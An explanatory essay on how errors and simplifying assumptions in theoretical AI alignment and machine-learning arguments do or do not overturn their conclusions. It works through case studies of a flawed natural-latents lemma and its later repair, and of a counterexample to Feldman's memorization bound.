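# When Errors and Approximations in Theoretical AI Alignment Arguments Change the Conclusion

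## What it means for a conclusion to survive an error

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend. Much of its theory concerns systems more capable than any available for testing, so researchers reason from mathematical models. They describe an idealized agent, an idealized human and a small set of choices, then work out what the agent would do. Machine learning theory, the study of why training methods work and how well, takes much the same approach. Both fields depend on simplifying assumptions, which researchers know or suspect are false in detail but adopt because the argument would be intractable without them. For example, researchers may assume that a human never makes mistakes, or that a growth curve keeps its shape for ten years.

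Sometimes a result turns out to depend heavily on one of these assumptions, or a proof or calculation turns out to be wrong. People who disliked the conclusion then tend to dismiss it, while people who liked it tend to reply that the basic point still stands. Either reaction can be right, depending on the kind of fault and how it affects the rest of the argument.

### Three kinds of fault

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on catastrophic risks, separates an argument's theory, model and calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, for example, one takes a general theory such as Newtonian mechanics, builds a model of the asteroid and its neighbours, and calculates. A similar division suits arguments that contain proofs. A proof can have a false step, a true theorem can rest on assumptions that do not hold in the world, and someone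 can make a mistake in a calculation or a fit (the choice of numbers that makes a formula match data).

A conclusion can be true even when the argument for it contains an error. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid, because cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. Similarly, an error that breaks a proof removes a reason to believe the theorem but doesn't show that the theorem is false. Showing that requires a counterexample, which is a case that meets every stated premise and violates the conclusion.

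Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, is the famous example of a conclusion surviving errors in attempts to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, none of which counted against the theorem. Andrew Wiles presented a far better attempt in June 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles worked on the gap for a year, at first alone and then with Richard Taylor, before realizing that an approach he had abandoned would close it. The proof published in 1995 is a repair. A repair restores some version of the failed result, whether through a new proof, an added condition or a corrected formula.

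How far a flaw should lower anyone's confidence depends on what else supports the conclusion. Ord and colleagues put this as a formula. Let X be the event in question and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a risk assessment puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's overall probability should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Once someone finds a fatal flaw, P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, is zero. The probability of catastrophe is then P(X | not A), its probability given that the argument is flawed, which could be high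 or low and can't be estimated from the flawed argument.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language and rejects any step that does not follow. People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended, as *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference explains.

People can easily misstate a theorem when they formalize it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and a proof of that formula may have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers, along with their variants, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. Some statements were false. Others had hypotheses that nothing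 can satisfy, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a proof of such a statement is valid but worthless. Bugs in Lean itself are a smaller but real concern. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) documents a bug that made two parts of Lean interpret the same text differently. The firm used this inconsistency to write a short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean's editor marked as correct. The bug lay outside the core that checks proofs, and the list of axioms that Lean prints on request revealed the trick. When Anthropic's model Claude wrote a full Lean proof of the theorem in 2026, the company also ran a tool to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

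An argument in ordinary prose can also go wrong by citing a true theorem for a claim the theorem does not prove. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved a theorem about the tendency of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to produce plausible falsehoods. They treat a model as a computable function from input texts to output texts, and they count any departure from a "ground truth" function as a hallucination. They list all the models and all the inputs, then define the ground truth so that it differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one input, and a variant of the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many. Xu and colleagues concluded that hallucination is inevitable for real models too.

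*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem. It also proves, in a compatible setting, that enough good training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. The two results do not conflict, because an infinite set can have very little probability. Suppose the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and input n turns up with probability 1/2ⁿ. There are infinitely many inputs after the twentieth, but their combined probability is less than one in a million. So the first theorem is true but does not support the claim that chatbots must often be wrong. The second theorem does not prove that any actual chatbot is reliable either, because it assumes, among other things, sufficient data and advance knowledge of how long inputs tend to be.

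A much-debated example in alignment is the common argument that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome, because certain theorems show that any other agent is liable to pick a strategy when a plainly better one is available. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* examines the theorems people cite and finds that none of them contains this claim. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives conditions on an agent's preferences under which the agent counts as an expected-utility maximizer. It does not address what an agent loses by violating those conditions. Some readers objected that the theorems are real and relevant, and that the dispute is over the word "coherence". They may be right, but the claim that other agents are liable to pick plainly worse strategies still needs an argument.

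A conclusion can still hold when the assumptions behind it fit the world poorly. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it is accurate enough for the purpose at hand. Newtonian mechanics, though strictly false, is adequate for many purposes, but it fails badly for the orbits of electrons.

Calculation errors are theoretically the least interesting of the three faults, but they can do the most damage. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A search routine in Java's standard libraries had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. In principle, the remedy is simply to redo the calculation and check whether the result still supports the conclusion.

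### How far an error travels

Whether a conclusion survives an error depends on the steps between the two. Suppose a room is 10 metres long, 5 wide and 3 high, and someone measures it with a faulty tape that overstates every length by 10%. The readings are 11, 5.5 and 3.3 metres.

Suppose a tape measure reads 10% too high, and someone uses it to measure a room that is 10 metres long, 5 metres wide and 3 metres high. The ratio of length to width still comes out at the correct value of 2, because both measurements are too high by the same percentage and the error cancels. If four other people measure the length with accurate tapes and all five measurements are averaged, the result is 10.2 metres, so the error shrinks from one metre to 20 centimetres. In the perimeter, the errors on the four walls add up, giving 33 metres instead of 30. In the volume, the errors multiply, giving about 200 cubic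 metres instead of 150, which is 33% too much. A product of ten factors that are each 10% too high is more than two and a half times the true value.

The 50 surplus cubic metres are an approximation error, the gap between the result of a simplified model or formula and that of the exact one. An error bound is a proved limit on the size of that gap, often a constant times the error in the premises. In this example, if the tape is off by no more than 10% in either direction, the percentage error in the volume is at most 3.31 times the percentage error of the tape.

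A quantitative conclusion is a claim about a number, such as "The volume is 200 cubic metres." A qualitative conclusion is a claim about direction, existence or ordering, such as "The room is longer than it is wide." The faulty tape makes the first conclusion wrong but doesn't affect the second. An error can also make a qualitative conclusion wrong. Suppose the owner has two heaters, rated for 180 and 120 cubic metres, and concludes from the measured volume that the room is too big for either. Both conclusions are qualitative, but only the one about the smaller heater is right.

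The two conclusions differ in how much error they can tolerate. A conclusion's breakdown point is how much an assumption must change before the conclusion stops holding. Given the measured volume, the verdict on the larger heater fails once the tape overstates lengths by about 3.5%, while the verdict on the smaller one holds until about 18.5%. The tape's actual error is 10%, so only the first verdict fails. A conclusion is robust if it still holds when the assumptions change within a stated range, and fragile if it fails or reverses under a small or plausible change. The range has to be stated because any conclusion will fail if its assumptions change enough.

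The economists Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, turn the usual order of work around: they fix a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that still deliver it. In their framework, as with the heaters, a more modest claim survives a wider range of assumptions. (Statisticians also use "breakdown point" for a property of estimators, which is a different thing.)

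*The Principle of Stability* (Fletcher, 2020) traces the demand that conclusions survive small errors to the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who held that a deduction is useful to a physicist only if its result "remains approximately exact when [the premise] is only approximately true". Duhem took his example from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. A particle slides without friction on a curved surface shaped something like a bull's head with infinitely long horns. Arbitrarily small differences in its starting position and speed decide whether it stays in a bounded area or goes off to infinity. The mathematics gives an exact yes-or-no answer, but no improvement in measurement would ever let anyone use it, so the breakdown point is zero.

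For a tape, the size of an error is a plain percentage. Many assumptions in alignment arguments are probability distributions, and there the usual yardstick is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a standard, asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q,

D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is measured in bits here, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, D(P‖Q) is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. D(Q‖P) is different, about 0.53 bits, because the first distribution supplies the weights.

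If Q instead gives tails a probability of one in a million, D(P‖Q) jumps to about 9 bits, because tails has probability one half under P and almost zero under Q. D(Q‖P) stays just under 1 bit. Lowering Q's probability of tails from one in a million to zero makes D(P‖Q) infinite. That change moves only a millionth of the probability, so two distributions can be nearly the same for most practical purposes and still be infinitely far apart in KL divergence.

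### Five outcomes

After someone finds a fault, the conclusion can end up in one of five positions.

1. The conclusion stands as stated. Either a repair restores the whole claim or the error never touched it. Fermat's Last Theorem has been here since 1995.
2. The conclusion stands with weaker numbers. The effect or the guarantee is still there, but a constant, an exponent or a margin is worse than people thought.
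3. The conclusion stands only under added conditions, which the original argument left out.
4. The conclusion is undecided. The argument has failed, and nobody has produced a replacement or a counterexample. Fermat's theorem spent about a year here after the reviewer's question to Wiles.
5. The conclusion is false. A counterexample or a corrected calculation contradicts it, as with the larger heater.

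The line between a false conclusion and one that needs added conditions is not always sharp. Mathematicians long held that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it has twice as many of each, so V − E + F is 4. Gregory Currie, discussing the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos, writes that such a counterexample typically reveals a hidden lemma, an unstated assumption in the proof, which mathematicians then add to the theorem as a condition. The formula is false as a claim about all polyhedra, but most people would still rather say that it stands under added conditions, because the restricted version covers nearly every solid they had in mind. How much a restricted version has to cover to deserve that description is a matter of judgement.

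## Natural latents: a false lemma and a theorem proved again a year later

A person and an AI system could make the same predictions about the world but organize them around different concepts. This would complicate alignment, because people state what they want in terms of their own concepts. For example, a developer who wants a system to keep patients healthy needs something inside the system to correspond to health. John Wentworth and David Lorell have been developing a theory of when such a correspondence must exist, and the essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the theory as a way to connect the internals of a neural network's model to those of a human's.

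In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof of a theorem that they expected to support nearly all their later work on natural latents. Within two months, two other researchers showed that a lemma in the proof was false. It took another ten months and a completely different proof to establish that the theorem was true.

### When concepts translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, meaning a quantity nobody observes directly. Suppose X₁ is whether a mirror is foggy and X₂ is whether your skin has goose pimples. Alice's latent might be the temperature, while Bob might use something else. The question is when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent contains hers.

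A natural latent is a latent that meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the latent accounts for everything the observables have in common, so once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror. Redundancy means that either observable alone is as informative about the latent as both together, so once you have seen the mirror, you can learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, and vice versa.

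If Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's latent satisfies at least mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediating latent to a pipe between the two observables, X₁ and X₂. Information present at both ends must have passed through the pipe, so anyone who knows what is in the pipe knows that information. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a function of every latent that satisfies mediation, then it satisfies redundancy, because X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate between the two observables and Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each.

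The failed proof was meant to derive one version of redundancy from another. In the deterministic version, each observable fixes the latent's value. In the stochastic version, each observable only has to give as much information about the latent as both give together, which may still leave a lot of uncertainty. Temperature is only a stochastic natural latent here, because you can't tell from a foggy mirror whether it is 8 degrees or 11. "Cold enough to fog the mirror" would be a deterministic one, provided that mirrors fog and goosebumps appear at about the same temperatures.

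Information theory supplies the error measures. H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ after someone learns X. I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the average number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still reveal about each other once Λ is known, and it equals a KL divergence, the measure of distance introduced in the previous section. Both kinds of latent have the mediation error I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The other two errors are

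- for a stochastic latent, I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁);
- for a deterministic latent, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).

The translation theorem tolerates errors of the deterministic kind well. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the error in Bob's mediation plus twice the error in Alice's redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

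Stochastic latents give messier guarantees but are easier to look for in data. An earlier paper by Wentworth and Lorell relied on them, which left an ugly caveat throughout, according to the post that introduces its replacement, also titled *Natural Latents*. They therefore wanted a theorem saying that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors not much larger, and they had offered $500 for a proof.

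### Why the exact case is not enough

The theorem is easy to prove when there are no errors. If stochastic redundancy holds exactly, a person who sees only the mirror or only the skin has the same beliefs about the temperature as someone who sees both. Either observation alone is therefore enough to determine those beliefs, so they can serve as a deterministic latent. The beliefs also mediate between the mirror and the skin. Once the beliefs are fixed, the actual temperature adds no information about either one, and since the two are independent given the temperature, they are also independent given the beliefs. In the example, there are only two possible states of belief, which correspond to "cold" and "warm".

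An arbitrarily small disturbance can destroy an exact natural latent, so the assumption that the conditions hold exactly has a breakdown point of zero. Suppose that fog on the mirror and goose pimples both appear on cold mornings and neither appears on warm ones, except that one morning in a million the mirror fogs while the skin stays smooth. Exact redundancy requires that seeing the mirror, the skin, or both leads to the same beliefs about the latent. Because fog and smooth skin can now occur together, someone who sees only fog must hold the same beliefs as someone who sees only smooth skin. The latent therefore can't distinguish cold mornings from warm ones, and the only exact natural latent left carries no information.

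Any real case, and certainly any comparison between a neural network and a person, will be approximate, and approximate cases behave in ways that exact ones do not. For example, the bias of a coin is a good stochastic latent for two long batches of flips, but the flips never determine its later decimal places. A deterministic latent has to drop some of those digits, and each digit it drops makes mediation a little worse. The exact argument does not show that there is always a good number of digits to keep.

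### The lemma of August 2025

The lemma is in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). It concerns a latent Λ whose two stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε, and a new latent Λ′ drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂, using only X₂. In the example, someone checks the skin, ignores the mirror, and writes down a temperature picked at random according to its probability given the skin. By construction, the mirror then gives no information about Λ′ beyond what the skin gives. According to the lemma, the opposite error, the information the skin gives about Λ′ beyond what the mirror gives, is at most 9ε.

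The main proof needed this because its second half worked only for latents with one redundancy error of exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell moved from such a latent to one where no change could reduce every error at once. They then showed that merging some of its values gave a deterministic latent without increasing any error.

The proof of the lemma has three steps.

The first scales the errors down by replacing Λ with a variable Γ that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. A blank carries no information, so every error in the lemma shrinks by the same factor p. If some distribution broke the 9ε bound, this replacement would give another that broke it with arbitrarily small errors. So it should be enough to prove the lemma for very small errors.

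The second step replaces KL divergence with something simpler. When P and Q are close together, and with natural logarithms,

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 × the sum, over all outcomes x, of (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

The sum on the right is an ordinary squared distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities.

The third step uses the triangle inequality from Euclidean geometry. A path from the distribution of Λ given X₂ to the distribution of Λ′ given X₁ passes through the distributions of Λ given both observables and Λ given X₁. Each of the three segments has an average length of at most √(ε/2), so the average distance between the endpoints is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this bound and doubling the result gives 9ε.

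Wentworth and Lorell searched numerically for the worst case and found nothing worse than about 8ε, just below the proved bound. They thought that 4ε might be provable. In the first comment under the post, Jeremy Gillen wrote that the scaling step felt like magic and made him "kinda suspicious".

### Where the proof fails

Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared first, so they decided to learn from it and improve its constant. Their *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* recounts that they found the flaw after about 20 hours of work and spent several more days confirming it.

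The argument fails because the first step does not establish the condition that the second step needs. The approximation in the second step is good only when Q(x)/P(x) is close to 1 at every outcome that matters. The first step multiplies P(x) and Q(x) by the same p, so their ratio doesn't change. The total divergence therefore goes to zero, but the two distributions get proportionally no closer at the outcomes where they differed.

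Two of the coins in the previous section were a fair one and one that lands tails once in a million tosses. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the fair coin to the other is about 6.2, while the formula in the second step gives about 1.2. If each coin's result is replaced by a blank with probability 0.999, the figures become 0.0062 and 0.0012, and the formula is still too low by a factor of about five.

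Wentworth and Lorell first thought the flaw might not be fatal, because every term of the expansion is multiplied by P(x) and the neglected terms therefore go to zero as well. But all the other terms go to zero at the same rate. The bound is on a ratio of errors, so shrinking both errors equally doesn't help establish it.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample, a distribution in which resampling multiplied the larger error by more than 10. Wentworth and Lorell then tried more extreme values, including probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹, and the violation kept growing. Gillen and Harwood soon worked out a case in which that factor goes to infinity, so replacing 9 with a larger constant would not make the lemma true.

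A smaller example shows how this happens. Let r be a tiny probability. The observables X₁ and X₂ are both 0 with probability 1 − 2r. With probability r, X₁ is 0 and X₂ is 1, and with probability r, both are 1. Let Λ be a copy of X₁. The mediation error and one of the redundancy errors are then zero. The other redundancy error is 2r bits, because X₂ is 1 with probability 2r, and in that case Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is one bit of uncertainty.

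If we now resample from X₂, Λ′ is 1 with probability 1/2 whenever X₂ is 1, even if X₁ is 0. Given only that X₁ is 0, the probability that Λ′ is 1 is about r/2. Also knowing that X₂ is 1 raises it to 1/2, a factor of about 1/r, and the logarithm of that factor goes into the new error.

| Probability r | New error divided by old error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.8 |
| 1 in a million | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 9.2 |
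| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 75 |

(The lemma assumes that every combination of values has some positive probability. Giving the missing combinations a probability far smaller than r satisfies that assumption and barely changes the figures.)

The ratio grows only with the logarithm of 1/r, so a search limited to ordinary probabilities finds modest ratios that appear to level off. In this example, the search would have to include probabilities below about one in 50 billion before the ratio passed 9. Computers also handle such small numbers badly. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier found some numerical counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but attributed them to numerical error. Gillen also suspected numerical error at first and spent a full day looking for the bug. A recalculation in SymPy, a symbolic algebra program that can carry far more digits, ruled out numerical error.

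The same example shows why the lemma's failure left the theorem open. The original Λ, a copy of X₁, is already a good deterministic latent, with a total error of 2r. Resampling spoils it, but a proof of the theorem doesn't have to use resampling.

The flaw now looks less damaging than Wentworth and Lorell initially thought, when they put the probability at more than 80% that it was fatal to "a pretty big chunk" of their theory. The translation theorem in the September 2025 paper never used the lemma and is still valid. But the flaw removed the paper's justification for considering only deterministic latents, which they had believed involved no loss of generality, and they added a correction to the *Natural Latents* post. Gillen spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the main theorem. In every case he tried, the best deterministic latent had at most about twice the error of the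 best stochastic one.

### A different measure of error

The lemma failed partly because it used KL divergence, which weights each outcome by the first of its two distributions. The lemma's assumptions weight outcomes by the original distribution, under which the troublesome combination (X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1, latent = 1) never happens, but its conclusion weights them by the resampled distribution, under which it does. Wentworth and Lorell soon proved, with some help from a language model, that a related bound holds if outcomes are weighted by the original distribution throughout. The error from imposing both redundancy conditions on a distribution, one after the other, is then at most the sum of the two separate errors.

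On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a version of the lemma for another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Instead of comparing P with Q directly, it compares each of them with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

Since M is at least half of P everywhere, the ratio P/M never exceeds 2, so its logarithm is at most one bit, and so is the whole divergence. The square root of the divergence obeys the triangle inequality (going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly), which KL divergence does not. The geometric argument therefore works without approximating or scaling anything down.

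Lorell's theorem covers all three conditions, with errors now measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the original latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and mediation error ε₃, resampling it from one observable makes one redundancy error zero and leaves each of the other two errors at no more than 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃). In the small example above, the resampled error is about 0.9 times the original for every tiny r, whereas the same distributions produced a factor of 75 under KL divergence.

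This repaired the lemma but not the theorem, because the second half of the original proof still used KL divergence. Lorell was also unsure about changing measures. Jensen–Shannon divergence has a natural meaning as the amount of information that a single sample gives about which of two distributions it came from. But the rest of the theory used KL divergence, and making one proof easier was a weak reason to rebuild all of it.

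Harwood and Gillen kept working on the KL version. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* includes the simple result that if a latent is any function of the two observables, its deterministic redundancy errors are at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂). So the theorem is easy to prove when the observables nearly determine each other. The hard cases are those where the observables share some information but each also contains a lot that the other doesn't.

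### The theorem of August 2026

In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof of the full theorem, written in Lean after about a month of work with large language models. It says that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent satisfies

total deterministic error ≤ C × total stochastic error of any latent whatever.

Each total is the sum of the three errors listed earlier, so the theorem is again stated in the original measure. Its proof doesn't use the false lemma.

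Lorell's value for C was 1771, which later revisions reduced to 698 and then to 96. Another contributor proved that C must be at least 1.948. Numerical experiments by both teams had suggested a value of around 1.84, which was again too low, though this time only slightly. A later version covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

As the previous section described, a valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement, and AI models wrote most of this one. But another researcher had formalized the conjecture by hand before the proof appeared, and deriving that version from Lorell's took only a little extra code. This leaves little doubt that the theorem is true, though it is less clear why. Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose, calling it unpresentable, and hopes that a proof with a constant close to the real one will be easier to learn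 from.

The size of the constant C matters in practice. A latent that carries no information is deterministic and has no redundancy error, so its total error is just the information that the observables share. The theorem guarantees a better latent only when C times the stochastic error is less than that. If the observables share one bit and C is 1771, the stochastic errors must add up to less than about 0.0006 bits. With C at 96 the threshold is about 0.01 bits, and with C at 2 it would be half a bit. Data from a real neural network could plausibly meet the last threshold, but the first would be hard to meet.

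### A stricter version fails

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so a deterministic latent could have a much larger mediation error than the stochastic one and offset it with smaller redundancy errors. One researcher who had been working on the problem disliked this and wanted to require a mediation error no larger than the stochastic latent's, then bound the redundancy errors. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to that version.

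Let X₁ be a fair coin flip, and let X₂ be a copy of it that is wrong with probability q. Let h be the uncertainty, in bits, about one given the other, and let I be the information they share, so that h + I = 1. When q is 10%, h is about 0.47 and I is about 0.53. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability λ and otherwise reveals nothing. Its mediation error is (1 − λ)I, because X₁ and X₂ remain dependent given the latent only when it reveals nothing. Its redundancy errors are λh and 0.

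A deterministic latent has no such intermediate option. If it is constant, its mediation error is I, which is slightly more than the stricter version allows. If it isn't constant, it must take different values for some of the four possible combinations of X₁ and X₂. These combinations can be arranged in a ring so that neighbours agree on one observable. Dividing the ring into separate pieces takes at least two cuts, and each cut adds h/2 to the redundancy errors, so they total at least h. A copy of X₁ achieves exactly h. The deterministic latent is therefore worse by a factor of h/(λh) = 1/λ, which is 100 when λ is 1% and can be made arbitrarily large by reducing λ.

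Allowing the deterministic latent's mediation error to exceed the original by a small fixed amount s removes the problem. The constant latent has zero redundancy errors, and its mediation error exceeds the original by λI, so it meets this condition whenever λ is at most s/I. Only larger values of λ can still cause trouble, and for those the factor 1/λ is less than I/s, which is about 53 if s is 0.01 bits and q is 10%. The sum version avoids the problem in the same way. When λ is 1%, the total error is about 0.530 bits for the stochastic latent and about 0.531 bits for the constant one.

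This happens because a stochastic latent can choose randomly between two deterministic ones and so achieve errors anywhere between theirs. There are only finitely many deterministic latents, so requiring an exact match on one error can rule out the nearest one over a tiny difference. The stricter conjecture was therefore fragile for a rather uninteresting reason, and a weaker version may well be true.

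### Agents who almost agree

All these results assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* had already shown in 2024 what can go wrong when the predictions are only close in KL divergence.

Suppose a communication channel carries a million bits. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind. Yet the million-bit message is a natural latent for Alice and the empty latent is natural for Bob, both with errors below a billionth of a bit. The two latents differ by a million bits.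 With longer channels and smaller probabilities, this difference can grow exponentially with the divergence.

In this example, a small probability on the other agent's view makes two quite different sets of predictions look fairly close under KL divergence. The lemma had the opposite problem, where a difference confined to extremely rare events made a tiny error look large. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between Alice and Bob is nearly one bit, the maximum. Using it would rule out this example, but wouldn't prove that agents who are close by that measure have matching latents.

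Some readers questioned whether the result was a problem. A single decisive experiment can lead a scientist to reorganize a whole subject, even though its result may take very few bits to report. If concepts are supposed to follow the evidence, they should sometimes change abruptly. That seems right for Alice and Bob, who believe in different worlds. But this argument is less reassuring for anyone who hoped that a small measured divergence between a network's predictions and a person's would show that their concepts match.

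*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* offers a partial remedy, again using resampling. If Alice and Bob both build their latents by resampling each observable from the others, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but the two agree to within about 100 bits on what any value implies about the channel. An addendum from July 2024 extends this to other distributions, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

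In terms of the five outcomes, the resampling lemma is false as stated in KL divergence, and so is the hoped-for claim that agents who are close by that measure must have similar natural latents. The main theorem was undecided for about ten months and now stands with weaker bounds. The failed proof would have limited the errors to at most 9ε when each of the three original errors was at most ε. With a constant of 96, the theorem guarantees only that they total at most 288ε. If someone lowers the constant to 3, which the known lower bound permits, the theorem will be at least as strong as the one Wentworth and Lorell thought they had in 2025.

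## Feldman's memorization bound: a disproved formula and an open conclusion

Neural networks that classify images usually get 95–100% of their training examples right, even when they get only 50–80% of new examples right. Some training examples are mislabeled or look nothing like the rest of their class, so a network can only get them right by memorizing their labels. Standard theory treats this memorization as a fault that good training should suppress. Memorization is also a privacy risk, because outsiders can sometimes use a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

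*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argued that memorizing such examples can be necessary for the best possible accuracy. It supported this with a theorem that quantifies how much accuracy a learner loses for each training example it fails to fit. In October 2026, *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, 2026) disproved the theorem with a counterexample that has three data points.

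### The argument and the theorem

Photographs of birds fall into many kinds, according to species, pose, lighting and so on. The distribution of kinds is long-tailed, meaning that a few are common and many are rare. A training set of n photographs will therefore include many that are the only example of their kind, called singletons. If a singleton's kind makes up about 1/n of all bird photographs, memorizing its label will probably help, because the learner can then label the whole kind correctly. If its kind is far rarer, memorizing it is useless. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learner has to memorize the useless singletons in order to memorize the useful ones.

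Feldman's basic model replaces each kind with a single point. There are N points, and each gets a weight drawn at random from a fixed list. Each point's frequency is its weight divided by the total. The learner sees n labelled draws and then predicts a label for every point. The labels are all correct, so fitting every observed point is the best policy, and Feldman asks how much the learner's prediction error rises when it doesn't.

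Let Q be the random frequency of a point, and let E stand for the average over all the ways the frequencies could have come out. For each singleton that the learner gets wrong, the theorem charges

τ₁ = E[Q² (1 − Q)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[Q (1 − Q)ⁿ⁻¹].

This is the expected frequency of a point, given that it appeared once in n draws. Similar formulas give the charges for points that appeared twice, three times and so on. According to the theorem, the learner's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at least the sum of these charges.

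Feldman calculated the error added by missing singletons for a Zipf distribution, a long-tailed distribution in which the second most common point is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 points and 50,000 draws, each missed singleton adds about 0.47/50,000, or roughly nine in a million, to the expected error rate. But about 17% of the draws, or some 8,500, are singletons. With two possible labels, a learner that guesses at random on them gets half of them wrong, which adds about 4 percentage points to an unavoidable error rate of 8.5%.

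### What the other counts reveal

The charge depends only on how often the point itself appeared. But the learner also sees how often every other point appeared, which can be informative because the frequencies must add up to 1.

One step of the proof rules out this information by assuming that, once we fix one point's frequency, the relative frequencies of the others look like a fresh draw from the list. If that were true, the other counts would provide no more information about the first point. Assylbekov and Takhanov refute the assumption with three points, A, B and C, and the list 1/4, 1/4, 1/2. Each point has weight 1/4 with probability 2/3 and weight 1/2 with probability 1/3. A's frequency can be 1/2 only if A has weight 1/2 and the other two have weight 1/4, so B and C must then be equally common. In a fresh draw, they would differ with probability 4/9.

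Now suppose that in three draws A appears once, B twice and C never. The table shows how this changes the probability of each combination of weights.

| Heavy points | Probability before the draws | Probability after the draws | Frequency of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or all | 33.3% | 33.5% | 1/3 |
| A | 14.8% | 12.6% | 1/2 |
| B | 14.8% | 25.1% | 1/4 |
| C | 14.8% | 6.3% | 1/4 |
| A and B | 7.4% | 12.9% | 2/5 |
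| A and C | 7.4% | 3.2% | 2/5 |
| B and C | 7.4% | 6.4% | 1/5 |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the probabilities after the draws, gives A an expected frequency of 0.3302. The theorem's formula, which uses only the fact that A appeared once, gives 0.3317. If each of the three points appears once, each has an expected frequency of exactly 1/3 by symmetry.

This becomes a counterexample if a fair coin decides each point's label and the learner labels every observed point correctly, except in samples where one point appears once and another twice. In those samples, it mislabels only the point that appears once. According to the theorem, this raises its error rate on such samples by at least 0.3317, but the actual increase is 0.3302.

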